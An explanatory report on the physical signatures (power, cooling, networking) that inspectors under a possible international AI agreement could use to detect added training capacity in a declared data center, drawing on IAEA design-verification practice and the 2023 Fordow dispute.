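# Physical signatures of added AI training capacity inside an existing data-center building

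## How an existing data center can gain AI training capacity

A data center is a building that supplies computers with electricity, removes their heat, and connects them to one another and to the outside world. The computers sit in steel cabinets about two meters tall, called racks, which stand in rows in large rooms called data halls. In an AI data center, most of the electricity goes to accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs built for the parallel arithmetic AI uses. The same accelerator can usually both train models, which is the long computation that sets their parameters, and run the finished models for customers.

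Data-center operators routinely fill empty rows, replace old chips and rewire networks, and much of this work leaves the walls and roof unchanged. This becomes a problem once governments agree to limit or track AI computing, because a data center that a country has honestly declared can gain capacity between inspections. Returning inspectors therefore need to know which signatures to look for, meaning observable physical features or measurements that change when someone adds capacity.

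### Why a declared building needs a second look

Detailed proposals for AI agreements tend to require that accelerators be kept where inspectors can reach them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator and the field's usual unit of computing capacity; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a recommended scenario called Plan A, takes a similar approach. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarizes the plan as requiring data centers to register, accept inspections and publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

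That leaves verifiers with two jobs, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats separately: accounting for the use of known AI data centers and making sure that nobody runs a hidden one. Satellites help with hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that imagery reliably reveals facilities above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their cooling equipment. The computers fit on roughly 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers looks out of place beside a building that small. A declared data center already has cooling equipment. A satellite image may show a new chiller if the addition needs one, but it cannot show how full the hall is.

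If every accelerator had a registered location, chip tracking could in principle reveal a thousand extra accelerators in a declared hall without a site visit. But the records are incomplete: Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. They guess that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work. A few thousand extra accelerators in one building would be less than one percent of that remainder. Devices that continuously monitor chips, power lines and network cables might eventually close the gap, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of them.

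Physical inspection is available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as currently deployable and names the drawback, which is that visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Whatever happens between visits has to be reconstructed from what the inspector finds on return, compared with a baseline record, the verified description of the building from an earlier visit. (Nuclear inspectors have a long-standing practice of this kind, design information verification.)

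### What an agreement would count

The proposals use different yardsticks, and the choice of yardstick decides which changes to a building would count as a breach.

AI training can be measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up a training run. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the four with numerical thresholds would all prohibit runs above a stated total: 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues), 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues), and 10^27 (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre). Because these limits apply to the total for a run, a modest building can exceed them given enough time.

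Operations per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast the equipment itself can compute. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything above 10^19 FLOP/s and license anything above 10^17; Aguirre's two limits are ten times higher. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, combines chips, speed and network in one definition. Its unit, the H100-equivalent, is 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any set of chips above 16 units is a "covered chip cluster" if the chips share a site, if the bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if a network lets them work on a task together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building meet that definition even if no cable connects them. The draft would also have governments keep unrelated computers out of the declared facilities, which would make inspections less confusing.

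Five of the eight proposals limit networking by restricting bandwidth or latency, the delay before data arrives. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say a data center can be unauthorized because it exceeds an agreed limit on either computing capacity or networking. Five of the eight proposals would monitor electricity consumption, but none of the policies in the comparison caps it, so power readings serve only as indirect evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest using measured energy to estimate the number of operations performed, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

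None of this is in force between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, while President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their November understanding concerns human control over military decisions, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out. National law does include computing thresholds. A US export rule of November 16, 2026 requires chip suppliers to get a permit before they sell advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*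 (2026) puts the threshold at roughly the capacity of 330 advanced Nvidia chips.

### Following electricity, heat and data through the building

The examples from here on use a hypothetical building. Its figures are assumptions, and the calculations based on them are this report's own. The building holds 8,000 H100-class accelerators, eight per server, and these 1,000 servers use about 10 MW. Storage, network equipment and ordinary servers bring peak demand to 12 MW, and the building can supply 20 MW.

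Electricity arrives from a substation at a high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, usually in several stages, to the few hundred volts that equipment in the building can use. Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers and switches, divides the supply into branches and cuts off a branch that develops a fault. The power then passes through uninterruptible power supplies, battery systems that carry the load for the minutes it takes backup generators to start. Cables or overhead metal bars carry the power to the racks, where power supplies convert it from alternating to direct current and small regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

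IT power is the electricity that reaches servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and losses along the way. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power, so a building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. If the invented building has a PUE of 1.3, its 12 MW of IT power requires 15.6 MW at the utility meter. If the operator tunes the cooling and lowers the PUE to 1.2, the same 15.6 MW supports 13 MW of IT power. The extra 1 MW is enough for another 100 servers with 800 accelerators. The electricity bill doesn't change, so an inspector wants to know the IT power itself.

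Even IT power gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. In the invented building, a server with eight accelerators draws 10 kW, or 1.25 kW per accelerator, because its processors, fans and network cards also draw power. If the meter there read 10 MW, someone using the 1 kW figure would estimate 10,000 accelerators when there were 8,000.

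Data centers also have more power equipment than they use. Operators keep duplicate power or cooling equipment in case of failures, which is called redundancy. N+1 means one more unit than the load needs, and 2N means a complete second set. In a 2N building, each of the two supply chains normally runs at half its rating or less, so unused transformer capacity is not evidence of anything by itself.

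Nearly all the power that enters a server leaves it as heat, so 12 MW of IT power requires the cooling plant to remove about 12 MW of heat. In the invented building, fans blow air through the servers. The warm air then passes over coils filled with cold water, which carries the heat to equipment on the roof or in the yard. The servers are air-cooled, but the outdoor plant at a site this size is often water-cooled. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers become economical at 5 to 10 MW, while a 1 MW site uses the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and hotels.

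Liquid cooling replaces the first part of this path. Coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, circulates the coolant and transfers the heat to the building's cooling system or to the air. Racks that hold 72 accelerators and draw around 140 kW need liquid cooling because moving air cannot practically remove that much heat from one cabinet.

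Accelerators exchange data over two networks. A very fast scale-up network connects the accelerators within one server or rack, such as the eight in an H100 server or the 72 in a newer liquid-cooled rack. The scale-out fabric, a high-bandwidth network of network cards and switches, connects servers or racks into one cluster. This fabric is largely optical, and each end of a fiber link has an optical transceiver, a module that converts between electrical and light signals. Separate, slower networks handle storage, management and outside traffic, and every data center has them, whether or not it is used for training.

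### Why counting chips is not enough

Training capacity is the computing power that a set of accelerators can use together to train one model. It depends on how many accelerators there are, how fast each one is, how much memory they have, and how well the network connects them.

The building's 8,000 accelerators, at 990 trillion operations per second each, have a combined peak of 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Real training runs reach only part of the peak. At an assumed 40 percent, the building would perform 10^24 operations in under four days and 10^27 in about ten years. The declared building is therefore already fast enough to break the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so the most urgent task under their agreement is to find out what the chips are doing. Under a limit of 10^27, the building is too slow to be of much concern unless it is enlarged.

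Memory determines the minimum number of chips needed to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the parameter itself, its latest correction and the running averages that the training method keeps. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes 200 of them, before any room for intermediate results. This is one reason why many weak chips don't add up to a strong one. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about consumer hardware, whose latency and memory make it far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

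The network matters because accelerators training the same model must repeatedly exchange updates to it. If four groups of 2,000 accelerators each train a copy of the trillion-parameter model on a different share of the data, the standard method requires the groups to average their updates after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each group must send 2 terabytes. A link of 25 gigabits per second, the figure in the treaty draft, would take almost eleven minutes to carry this, while the step itself takes seconds. A full scale-out fabric, with a 400-gigabit port for every accelerator, could do the exchange in well under a second.

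It is unclear how firm this barrier is. Researchers have methods that exchange data less often, and Koopmanschap and Barten count low-bandwidth training among the trends that make any computing threshold harder to maintain. But according to Astral Codex Ten in 2026, the largest successful decentralized run had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. For now, the lack of a fast network between two groups of accelerators sharply reduces what they can do together, but it would be unwise for a treaty to assume that this limit is permanent.

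### Four ways to grow

The cheapest way for an operator to add capacity is to use the building's spare electrical supply. The invented building can supply 20 MW and draws 12 MW at peak, leaving 8 MW spare, though some of that may be reserved for redundancy. In Case 1, the operator installs 50 liquid-cooled racks of 72 accelerators, 3,600 in all. At an assumed 140 kW per rack, they draw about 7 MW and raise the peak to 19 MW, so the operator doesn't need to ask the utility for a larger supply. The building's declared computing capacity was below the ceiling that Miotti and colleagues propose, but the building now holds 11,600 accelerators and would exceed that ceiling, at 1.15 × 10^19 FLOP/s, even if the new ones were no faster than an H100.

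In Case 2, the operator adds 200 of the same racks, which together hold 14,400 accelerators and draw about 28 MW. Peak demand would reach 40 MW, twice what the building can deliver, so the operator needs another 20 MW from a larger grid connection or on-site generators, as well as a larger cooling plant.

Replacement needs no extra power. In Case 3, the operator replaces the 1,000 servers with about 70 of the new racks, which use the same 10 MW. The number of accelerators falls from 8,000 to 5,040, which would count as a reduction of more than a third under an agreement that only counted chips. But the building's total computing speed rises if each new chip is more than 1.6 times as fast as an old one, as is usually the case with a new generation. The H100-equivalent is designed to deal with this problem.

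In Case 4, the operator joins four separate networks of 2,000 chips into one network of 8,000, without adding accelerators. All the chips can then work on a single model, which can be larger or finish sooner than the four models they could previously train side by side. The legal effect depends entirely on the text of the agreement. The draft from If Anyone Builds It already counts chips that share a site as one cluster, so joining the networks would not break any additional limit. Under a networking limit of the kind Wasil and colleagues describe, installing the new cables could be a violation by itself.

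Operators often combine these changes in a refurbishment. For example, they may install new racks and a new network together, and keep the old servers running for other work. The table lists each change separately, with its effects on the three systems.

| Way of growing | Case | Electricity | Heat | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling spare capacity | 1: 50 racks added, about 7 MW | Higher load on the existing supply; new feeds to the racks | About 7 MW more to remove; liquid cooling arrives | New racks with their own scale-up networks; new fabric links |
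| Expanding beyond spare capacity | 2: 200 racks added, about 28 MW | New supply, transformers and switchgear, plus feeds to the racks | About 28 MW more to remove; larger plant and liquid cooling | As in Case 1, on four times the scale |
| Replacing old chips | 3: 1,000 servers give way to about 70 racks at 10 MW | Total about the same; delivery concentrated on far fewer racks | Total about the same; most of it moves from air to liquid | Old server links removed; new scale-up networks and fabric |
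| Joining separate clusters | 4: four networks of 2,000 become one of 8,000 | Little change beyond the added switches and transceivers | Little change | New switches and fiber between the four groups |

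## Preparing the visit and recording a baseline

An inspector can recognize these four changes only by comparing the building with a baseline record made beforehand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries don't divert material to weapons, has worked on this problem for decades. It requires countries to describe each plant in advance, sends inspectors to check the description, and keeps sending them back until the plant has been dismantled.

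### Design information verification

The IAEA calls these checks design information verification. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes the practice, drawing on a workshop where many participants had been IAEA inspectors or had supported their work.

The plant's operator fills in a questionnaire about the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the places where nuclear material sits and moves, and the procedures for keeping track of it. The national authorities pass the answers on to the IAEA. Inspectors study them alongside engineering drawings, photographs and published material before visiting the site. There, they measure the building with tape measures and laser distance meters, and look for any hallway, pipe trench, basement or mezzanine that could extend the working area beyond what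 the operator declared. They also count and measure the main equipment and follow the pipes that connect it. From all this they compile an essential equipment list of the items that affect what the plant can do and how much it can handle.

An operator can expand a plant after the first verification, sometimes at very short notice, so inspectors repeat the verification at least once a year. They may also repeat it after a modification that changes the plant's nominal capacity. Inspectors select a limited number of objectives for each repeat visit and build up their knowledge of the plant over several visits.

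Originally, a country could wait to hand over the information until 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. A stricter later version of the rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the first design information as soon as someone decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). A similar rule for data centers would work well for Case 2, because an operator who needs another 20 MW has to plan and build for a long time before any accelerator runs. It would give little warning of Case 4, where an operator might decide to join the four networks and finish the job within weeks. An agreement needs to separately require operators to declare changes of that kind before making them.

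### What changed at Fordow

Iran's safeguards agreement contains such a duty, and a dispute in January 2023 concerned this kind of change. The Fordow plant enriches uranium with centrifuges, which spin fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. Fordow had two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each.

According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran declared in November 2022 that two centrifuge cascades it had operated separately could now be operated as an interconnected pair. Inspectors confirmed the arrangement on November 22. They made an unannounced inspection on January 16, 2023, and later that day Iran switched the cascades to a different mode of operation. At the next unannounced inspection, on January 21, inspectors found the cascades connected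 in a substantially different way from the one Iran had declared. Two days later, the IAEA wrote to Iran that Iran should have declared the change beforehand. On January 25, Iran supplied an updated questionnaire and inspectors verified the new arrangement.

The plant still had its two cascades, and it still took in uranium enriched up to 5 percent and produced uranium enriched up to 60 percent. An inspector who had only counted centrifuges, or had only compared the declared input and output, would have had no reason to object. The inspectors noticed the change because they had a verified description of how the cascades were connected, and they noticed it quickly because the two inspections were five days apart. With one visit a year, the new connections could have gone unseen for most of a year.

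Iran rejected the complaint. According to World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*, a foreign ministry spokesman said the November questionnaire had specified "all the modes of enrichment". The IAEA held to its view in March, when its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2023/9)* (2023) again described the configuration as inconsistent with the design information Iran had declared at the time. Such questionnaires are confidential, so outsiders can't settle who was right. But the dispute is a good reason to record connections as a drawing that shows which outlet feeds which inlet, because a list of permitted modes leaves more room for interpretation.

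Case 4 closely resembles Fordow, since in both cases the same equipment gains a new ability from new connections. However, enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can collect and analyze. The IAEA's March report also mentions uranium particles found at Fordow whose enrichment didn't match the declared level. Data-center inspectors would lack this advantage, because a fiber leaves no such trace once technicians have unplugged it.

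### From hidden rooms to hidden connections

Baker and colleagues suggest using design information verification in data centers to find hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster in a declared building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that unreported chips could sit among the declared ones in a server room, in an area that supposedly contains no chips, or in a secret room. It proposes design information verification to find secret rooms and suggests that operators declare what each room is for. For chips in known rooms, it proposes separate inspections in which inspectors monitor the exits.

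All four cases in the hypothetical building take place in declared halls, so a search for secret rooms would miss them. IAEA inspectors already check equipment and piping as well as rooms. Data-center inspectors would likewise have to check transformers, coolant pipes and network cables.

### What goes into the baseline record

The closest published proposal is in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. One counterpart is a confidential hardware inventory report, in which a data center would list its chips, processors, servers, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no organization has the power to demand it. The inventory would help with Cases 1 to 3, but it can't show how the parts are connected, and it leaves out the power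 supply. A baseline record for the invented building needs about seven kinds of document.

The most useful place to start is the single-line electrical diagram, which electricians already keep for maintenance. It draws each circuit as one line, however many conductors it has, and traces the supply from the utility connection to the feeds in the halls. The inspector can use the ratings marked next to each component to check that the building can supply 20 MW of IT power and to work out how much of the 8 MW of spare electrical capacity is reserved for redundancy.

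Inspectors can use nameplates to match the diagram to the installed equipment. The nameplate on a transformer, generator or chiller lists its maker, rating, year and serial number. If the plate and the diagram disagree at the first visit, the operator has to explain why. At later visits, the inspector can use the serial number to check whether the same unit is still there. Somebody could replace a plate, so the record should also include the unit's dimensions and a photograph of the whole machine.

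The cooling diagram is the counterpart of the single-line diagram for power. It shows chillers, pumps, heat exchangers and the pipes between them, with the diameter of each pipe, which limits how much water can flow and therefore how much heat it can carry away. It should also show branches that end in a closed valve. Builders often leave these for future expansion, and the next inspector will want to know whether anything has been connected to them. In the invented building, the diagram should state that no coolant pipes run to the racks, because Cases 1, 2 and 3 all bring liquid cooling into a building that had none.

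The record of the halls needs a floor plan that shows every rack position, including the empty ones. Suppose the 1,000 servers stand four to a rack, in 250 racks at 40 kW each. The plan would list the contents, weight and power feeds of each rack. After the replacement in Case 3, an inspector would find about 70 racks at 140 kW each, which would not match the plan even though the total power was the same.

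A cable schedule is a table that lists each cable with its type, its route and the two ports it connects. It is the counterpart of the piping at Fordow, and it is the longest document and the one that changes most in Case 4. With a network port for every accelerator, the building has at least 8,000 links between servers and switches. That is too many to trace by hand, but the inspector can check a random sample. If one entry in twenty is wrong, tracing 60 cables gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. A random sample is much less likely to find a few important cables, so the inspector should separately examine every route between the four groups of 2,000 accelerators.

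Photographs and laser scans record details that inspectors may not think to write down. The IAEA learned their value at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan, where inspectors began in 1996 with tape measures, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. From 2002 they used a laser scanner that maps a room in three dimensions, typically in less than five minutes and to within about a millimeter. When an inspector repeats the scan later, software highlights anything that has moved by about a centimeter. Durst and colleagues also report that solid objects block the beam, and that inspectors had to combine several scans in crowded rooms, which took considerable time. Many inspectors couldn't read the engineering drawings they were supposed to compare with the results.

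A data hall is easier to scan than a room full of tanks and pipes. If the 250 racks stand in ten rows of 25, there are eleven aisles, each less than 20 meters long. Two scans per aisle would take under two hours in total, plus the time to set up and merge them. But the scanner records only surfaces, so it can't show how many accelerators are behind a closed door, just as it couldn't show the inside of a tank at Rokkasho.

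Meter readings need more context than the other documents. IT power and utility power both fall when the accelerators are idle, and utility power also rises on hot days because cooling uses more power. A single reading is therefore almost useless for comparison. The inspector should record several weeks of readings from both meters, along with the outdoor temperature and what the operator said was running.

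The baseline describes the building on one date. Data-center technicians replace failed parts all the time, so an inspector who returns after a year will find hundreds of innocent differences. An essential equipment list like the IAEA's would help by identifying the items whose changes need an explanation, such as transformers, coolant distribution units (CDUs) and large network switches, but not disk drives. The operator can log changes to the listed items as they happen, and the inspector can compare the log with the building.

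The first visit deserves the most care because any accelerators that inspectors miss become part of the baseline. Later inspectors would compare the hall with that inaccurate record and find no change.

### How far inside to look, and what it reveals

The observations in the table range from those that hardly bother an operator to those that could expose its most valuable secrets. They start at the utility yard and end at an open rack. The safeguards in the last column are suggestions for the invented building.

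| Where the inspector looks | What the record gains | What an outsider could learn | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility yard and roof | Number, size and nameplates of transformers, generators and cooling units | Total capacity, much of which satellite images already suggest | An agreed route and agreed camera positions |
| Electrical and pump rooms | Switchgear, battery systems, pumps and pipe sizes | Which failures would stop the site, which matters to a saboteur | Diagrams stay at the site |
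| Power and heat meters | Peak and average load | When the operator trains models and how fully it uses its chips | Hourly or daily totals in place of second-by-second data |
| Aisles of the data hall | Rack positions, power feeds and coolant connections | Suppliers, customers and the pace of expansion | Covers over names and logos |
| Cable trays and network racks | Routes and endpoints of cables | The design of the cluster and the largest job it can run | Code numbers for ports; tracing by sample |
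| An open rack | Number and type of accelerators | Unreleased hardware; a chance to tamper with machines that hold a model | The inspector picks the rack, and the operator's staff open it and handle the parts |

The IAEA calls such restrictions managed access. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) says a country may request them to protect sensitive nuclear know-how, meet safety or security requirements, or protect commercial secrets. The country can name the places in advance. The restrictions must still let inspectors provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared material or activities. In a data hall, the operator could cover a customer's logo under this rule, but could curtain off a third of the racks only if the inspector could get the same assurance another way, for example by measuring the power that goes to those racks.

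A country may refuse even this much if the building has military uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that physical inspections may become much harder when AI data centers are on military installations, because the risk of leaking sensitive information is greater. It proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. That is easy to require of new buildings, but if a defense ministry already uses the hall, either the ministry or the AI operator would have to move out.

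The record itself is also sensitive, because a file with the complete electrical, cooling and network plans of a major data center would be valuable to thieves and saboteurs. At Rokkasho, the inspectors kept the operator's drawings in locked cabinets under joint seal and analyzed their scans in an office at the plant, while the Japanese authorities made sure that no hard disk with scan data left for Vienna. A data-center operator would probably insist on something similar. But if the record stays on site, inspectors who lose access to the building also lose the record. In June 2026, a year after the military attacks on Fordow, the IAEA reported that it had no access to the plant and no information about its status. An inspectorate could limit this loss by keeping a less detailed copy elsewhere, with nameplates, rack counts and meter totals but without the cable schedule.

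Notice periods involve a similar compromise. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, they normally announce a visit at least 24 hours ahead. If they are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Operators use the time to protect secrets and arrange escorts. How much they could also hide in that time depends on the signature. Nobody can remove 50 liquid-cooled racks and their pipes in a day, but technicians can change network connections much faster.

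For centrifuge plants, governments agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors into the cascade halls a limited number of times a year without advance warning. Much of their work there is visually checking for changes to the equipment and piping that could allow higher enrichment, which they can do without learning how the centrifuges work inside. Similar access would suit the aisles and cable trays of a data hall, where the layout of the equipment matters more than its internal design.

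### Two tests for every signature

A match or mismatch with the baseline is evidence about whether someone added training capacity, but neither is proof. For each signature, the strength of that evidence depends on whether capacity could be added without producing the signature and whether something else could produce it.

A signature is hard to hide if any addition above a stated size must produce it. An inspector who looks properly and doesn't find it can then rule out an addition of that size. A signature is ambiguous if it also appears for other reasons, so finding it only justifies further questions. Heat can be both hard to hide and ambiguous. The 50 racks of Case 1 must release about 7 MW of it while running at full power, but 7 MW of ordinary servers would release just as much. By contrast, a delivery note for 50 racks of a named model is strong evidence if the inspector finds it,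 but the racks could easily arrive without the inspector ever seeing the paperwork.

The IAEA's Physical Model, an internal encyclopedia of the steps in producing and processing nuclear material, lists the equipment, materials and techniques that indicate each step and rates each indicator as strong, medium or weak. Reed and Feldman (2021) explain in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* that the rating measures only how specific an indicator is to one step, not whether the step requires it. They propose a separate rating for that, called intrinsic importance. In their example, manufacturers can make centrifuge rotors from either maraging steel (a very strong alloy) or carbon fiber. Neither material is necessary, so an analyst who finds no maraging steel can't conclude that a country has no centrifuges.

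Reed and Feldman also point out that some things deserve attention even when they don't identify a particular activity. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, appears in several steps of the nuclear fuel cycle, so finding it doesn't identify which step is under way, but an inspector would always want to know why it was there. A CDU in the invented building would be similar. Its presence wouldn't show whether it cooled accelerators, or how many, but the operator would have to explain it because the baseline shows an air-cooled building.

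The answers to both questions change with the size of the addition. One new 140 kW rack adds about 1 percent to the building's 12 MW peak, which ordinary variation could easily mask, while fifty add 58 percent. The answers also change with time, as Reed and Feldman point out for nuclear plants when they suggest organizing the Physical Model by phase of operation. A machine that winds carbon fiber into rotors belongs in a workshop, not on the floor of a working enrichment plant. In a data center, new racks that are still switched off take up floor space and need pipes and cables, but they draw no power and give off no heat. An inspector would miss them on the meters but see them by walking the aisles with the rack plan.

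Few signatures allow a definite yes or no to either question. Statisticians handle this uncertainty with a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the signature after an addition divided by the probability of seeing it without one.

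## Checking transformers, switchgear and spare electrical capacity

An operator who adds accelerators has to power them with either the equipment listed in the baseline record or new equipment. New transformers and switchgear are bulky, carry nameplates and often take a year or more to arrive, so a returning inspector has a good chance of noticing them. An addition that fits within the spare capacity of existing equipment leaves much less physical evidence, so most of the electrical inspection consists of working out how large such an addition could be.

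### From the substation to the racks

The substation is the easiest place to start, because much of it is visible from outside the fence. An upgrade there adds another large transformer with its own foundation, breakers and cables. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, count power infrastructure among the investments that governments can watch in other countries without those countries' cooperation. However, a substation may also supply neighboring factories or homes, so the inspector needs to know which of its circuits lead to the data center.

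Those circuits end at the medium-voltage switchgear, which works at several thousand volts or more. An operator can extend it by adding cabinets at one end or by fitting a breaker into an empty compartment. The nameplate lists the voltage and the maximum continuous current. The supply is normally three-phase, so its capacity is √3 × voltage × current. A 1,200-amp breaker on a 13,800-volt supply can carry 28.7 million volt-amperes (MVA). That is more than the extra supply Case 2 requires, so the baseline should list every unused breaker.

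The inspector next checks the unit transformers, which supply the halls. A 3 MVA model is about the size of a delivery van. To convert its rating to megawatts, the inspector multiplies by the power factor, which measures how closely the current follows the voltage. At a power factor of 0.95, a 3 MVA transformer can deliver 2.85 MW. Some transformers have a second, higher rating that applies when fans cool them. The inspector should record both ratings and check at later visits whether anyone has added fans.

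An operator who wants backup for a new load also adds generators, each with a fuel supply and an exhaust stack. But training jobs save their progress at intervals, so an operator may leave a new training cluster without backup and let it stop during a power cut. Finding no new generators is therefore weak evidence that no load has been added.

Many uninterruptible power supply (UPS) cabinets accept extra power modules, so an upgrade can leave the outside unchanged, and the inspector has to open the cabinets and count the modules. Power calculations also have to include UPS losses, which *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the path from power plant to chip, puts at 2 to 4 percent. With those losses, 12 MW of IT power requires 12.2 to 12.5 MW at the UPS input.

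Busways, the overhead metal bars that carry power along the rows, are closer to the accelerators and give more specific evidence. Suppose the building's busways are rated at 1,600 amps and 415 volts. Each can deliver about 1.1 MW, enough for a row of 25 racks at 40 kW but only seven racks at 140 kW. Case 1 would need about eight busways, or sixteen if each rack has two independent feeds. The operator may have installed some of these busways in advance in an empty part of the hall.

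Case 3 could reuse the ten busways that serve the old servers, because each can supply seven of the 70 new racks. Electricians would still have to change the tap-off boxes that connect the racks to the busways. A 40 kW rack draws about 59 amps from this supply, and a 140 kW rack draws about 205. Larger boxes and cables, or several sets of them per rack, may be the only electrical change in Case 3, and an inspector can see them from the aisle.

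### How long new equipment takes to arrive

Shortages have caused long waits for much of this equipment. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer, the large type found in substations, and 44 weeks for switchgear. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* (2026) again gives a US average near 128 weeks for transformers, with three to five years for the biggest units, and reports that some switchgear suppliers have effectively sold their output through 2028.

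The unit transformers at a data center are smaller and closer to what utilities call distribution transformers. The wait for these was three to six months in 2019 and had grown to one to two years or longer in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* (2026). Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026) gives lead times from the low 30s to 40 weeks for most switchgear, UPS equipment and power distribution units in the Americas. Large generators take 100 to 105 weeks, up from 60 to 70 in 2024.

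These figures don't fully agree. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* reports waits of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, twice the top of Linesight's range, and up to 50 weeks for transformers. Part of the difference is that McKinsey gives the longest waits, while Linesight gives the range for much of the market. In POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, the broker Patrick Tarver denies that there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. Tarver earns a margin on such sales, and POWER notes that his view is difficult to validate. But inspectors should take his figure seriously, because they need to know how quickly a determined operator could get a transformer rather than the average wait.

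xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, suggests that the answer can be under a year. In May 2025, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the first phase was fully operational and drawing 150 MW through a newly built substation, less than a year after the announcement of the project. A second substation was due to connect that fall. A buyer can avoid the average wait if the utility has transformers in stock or if someone reserved factory slots long before, and McKinsey reports that the largest cloud companies now reserve slots earlier.

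All these waits end at delivery. Crews then have to prepare a foundation, pull cables, test the equipment and often arrange a shutdown to connect it. For one unit transformer on a prepared foundation, this might take only a few weeks and could fit between two annual visits. The long delay comes before delivery, when there is nothing on site to see, so inspectors can use it as a warning only if the agreement gives them access to purchase orders and factory reservations.

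### Calculating spare electrical capacity

The invented building's 8 MW of spare electrical capacity is its 20 MW supply minus its 12 MW peak, so an error in either figure makes the result wrong. The peak comes from the meters. To check the 20 MW, the inspector follows the single-line diagram and adds up the ratings at each level, leaving out equipment held in reserve and the power that cooling and losses consume. The level with the lowest total sets the limit. For example, a building with transformers for 30 MW of IT power but a UPS for 20 MW can supply only 20 MW of protected power.

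For the transformers, the calculation is:

IT power = number of transformers × rating × power factor ÷ (1 + overhead)

If cooling and losses add 25 percent to IT power, the building needs 25 MW to support 20 MW of IT power. At a power factor of 0.95, this is 26.3 MVA, which requires nine 3 MVA transformers before any reserve.

Case 1 fits within the 8 MW, so the operator needs no new transformer. An inspector who finds the same nine transformers, with the same serial numbers, can't rule out Case 1 or a slightly larger addition. At 140 kW a rack, 8 MW can power 57 racks with 4,104 accelerators. Missing an addition of that size would be serious if accelerators at several sites can train together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 5,000 chips as an example of a group small enough to escape notice but large enough to contribute to a big distributed run.

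Case 2 exceeds the spare capacity by 20 MW. By the same calculation, this requires another 26.3 MVA, so the operator would have to go from nine transformers to eighteen.

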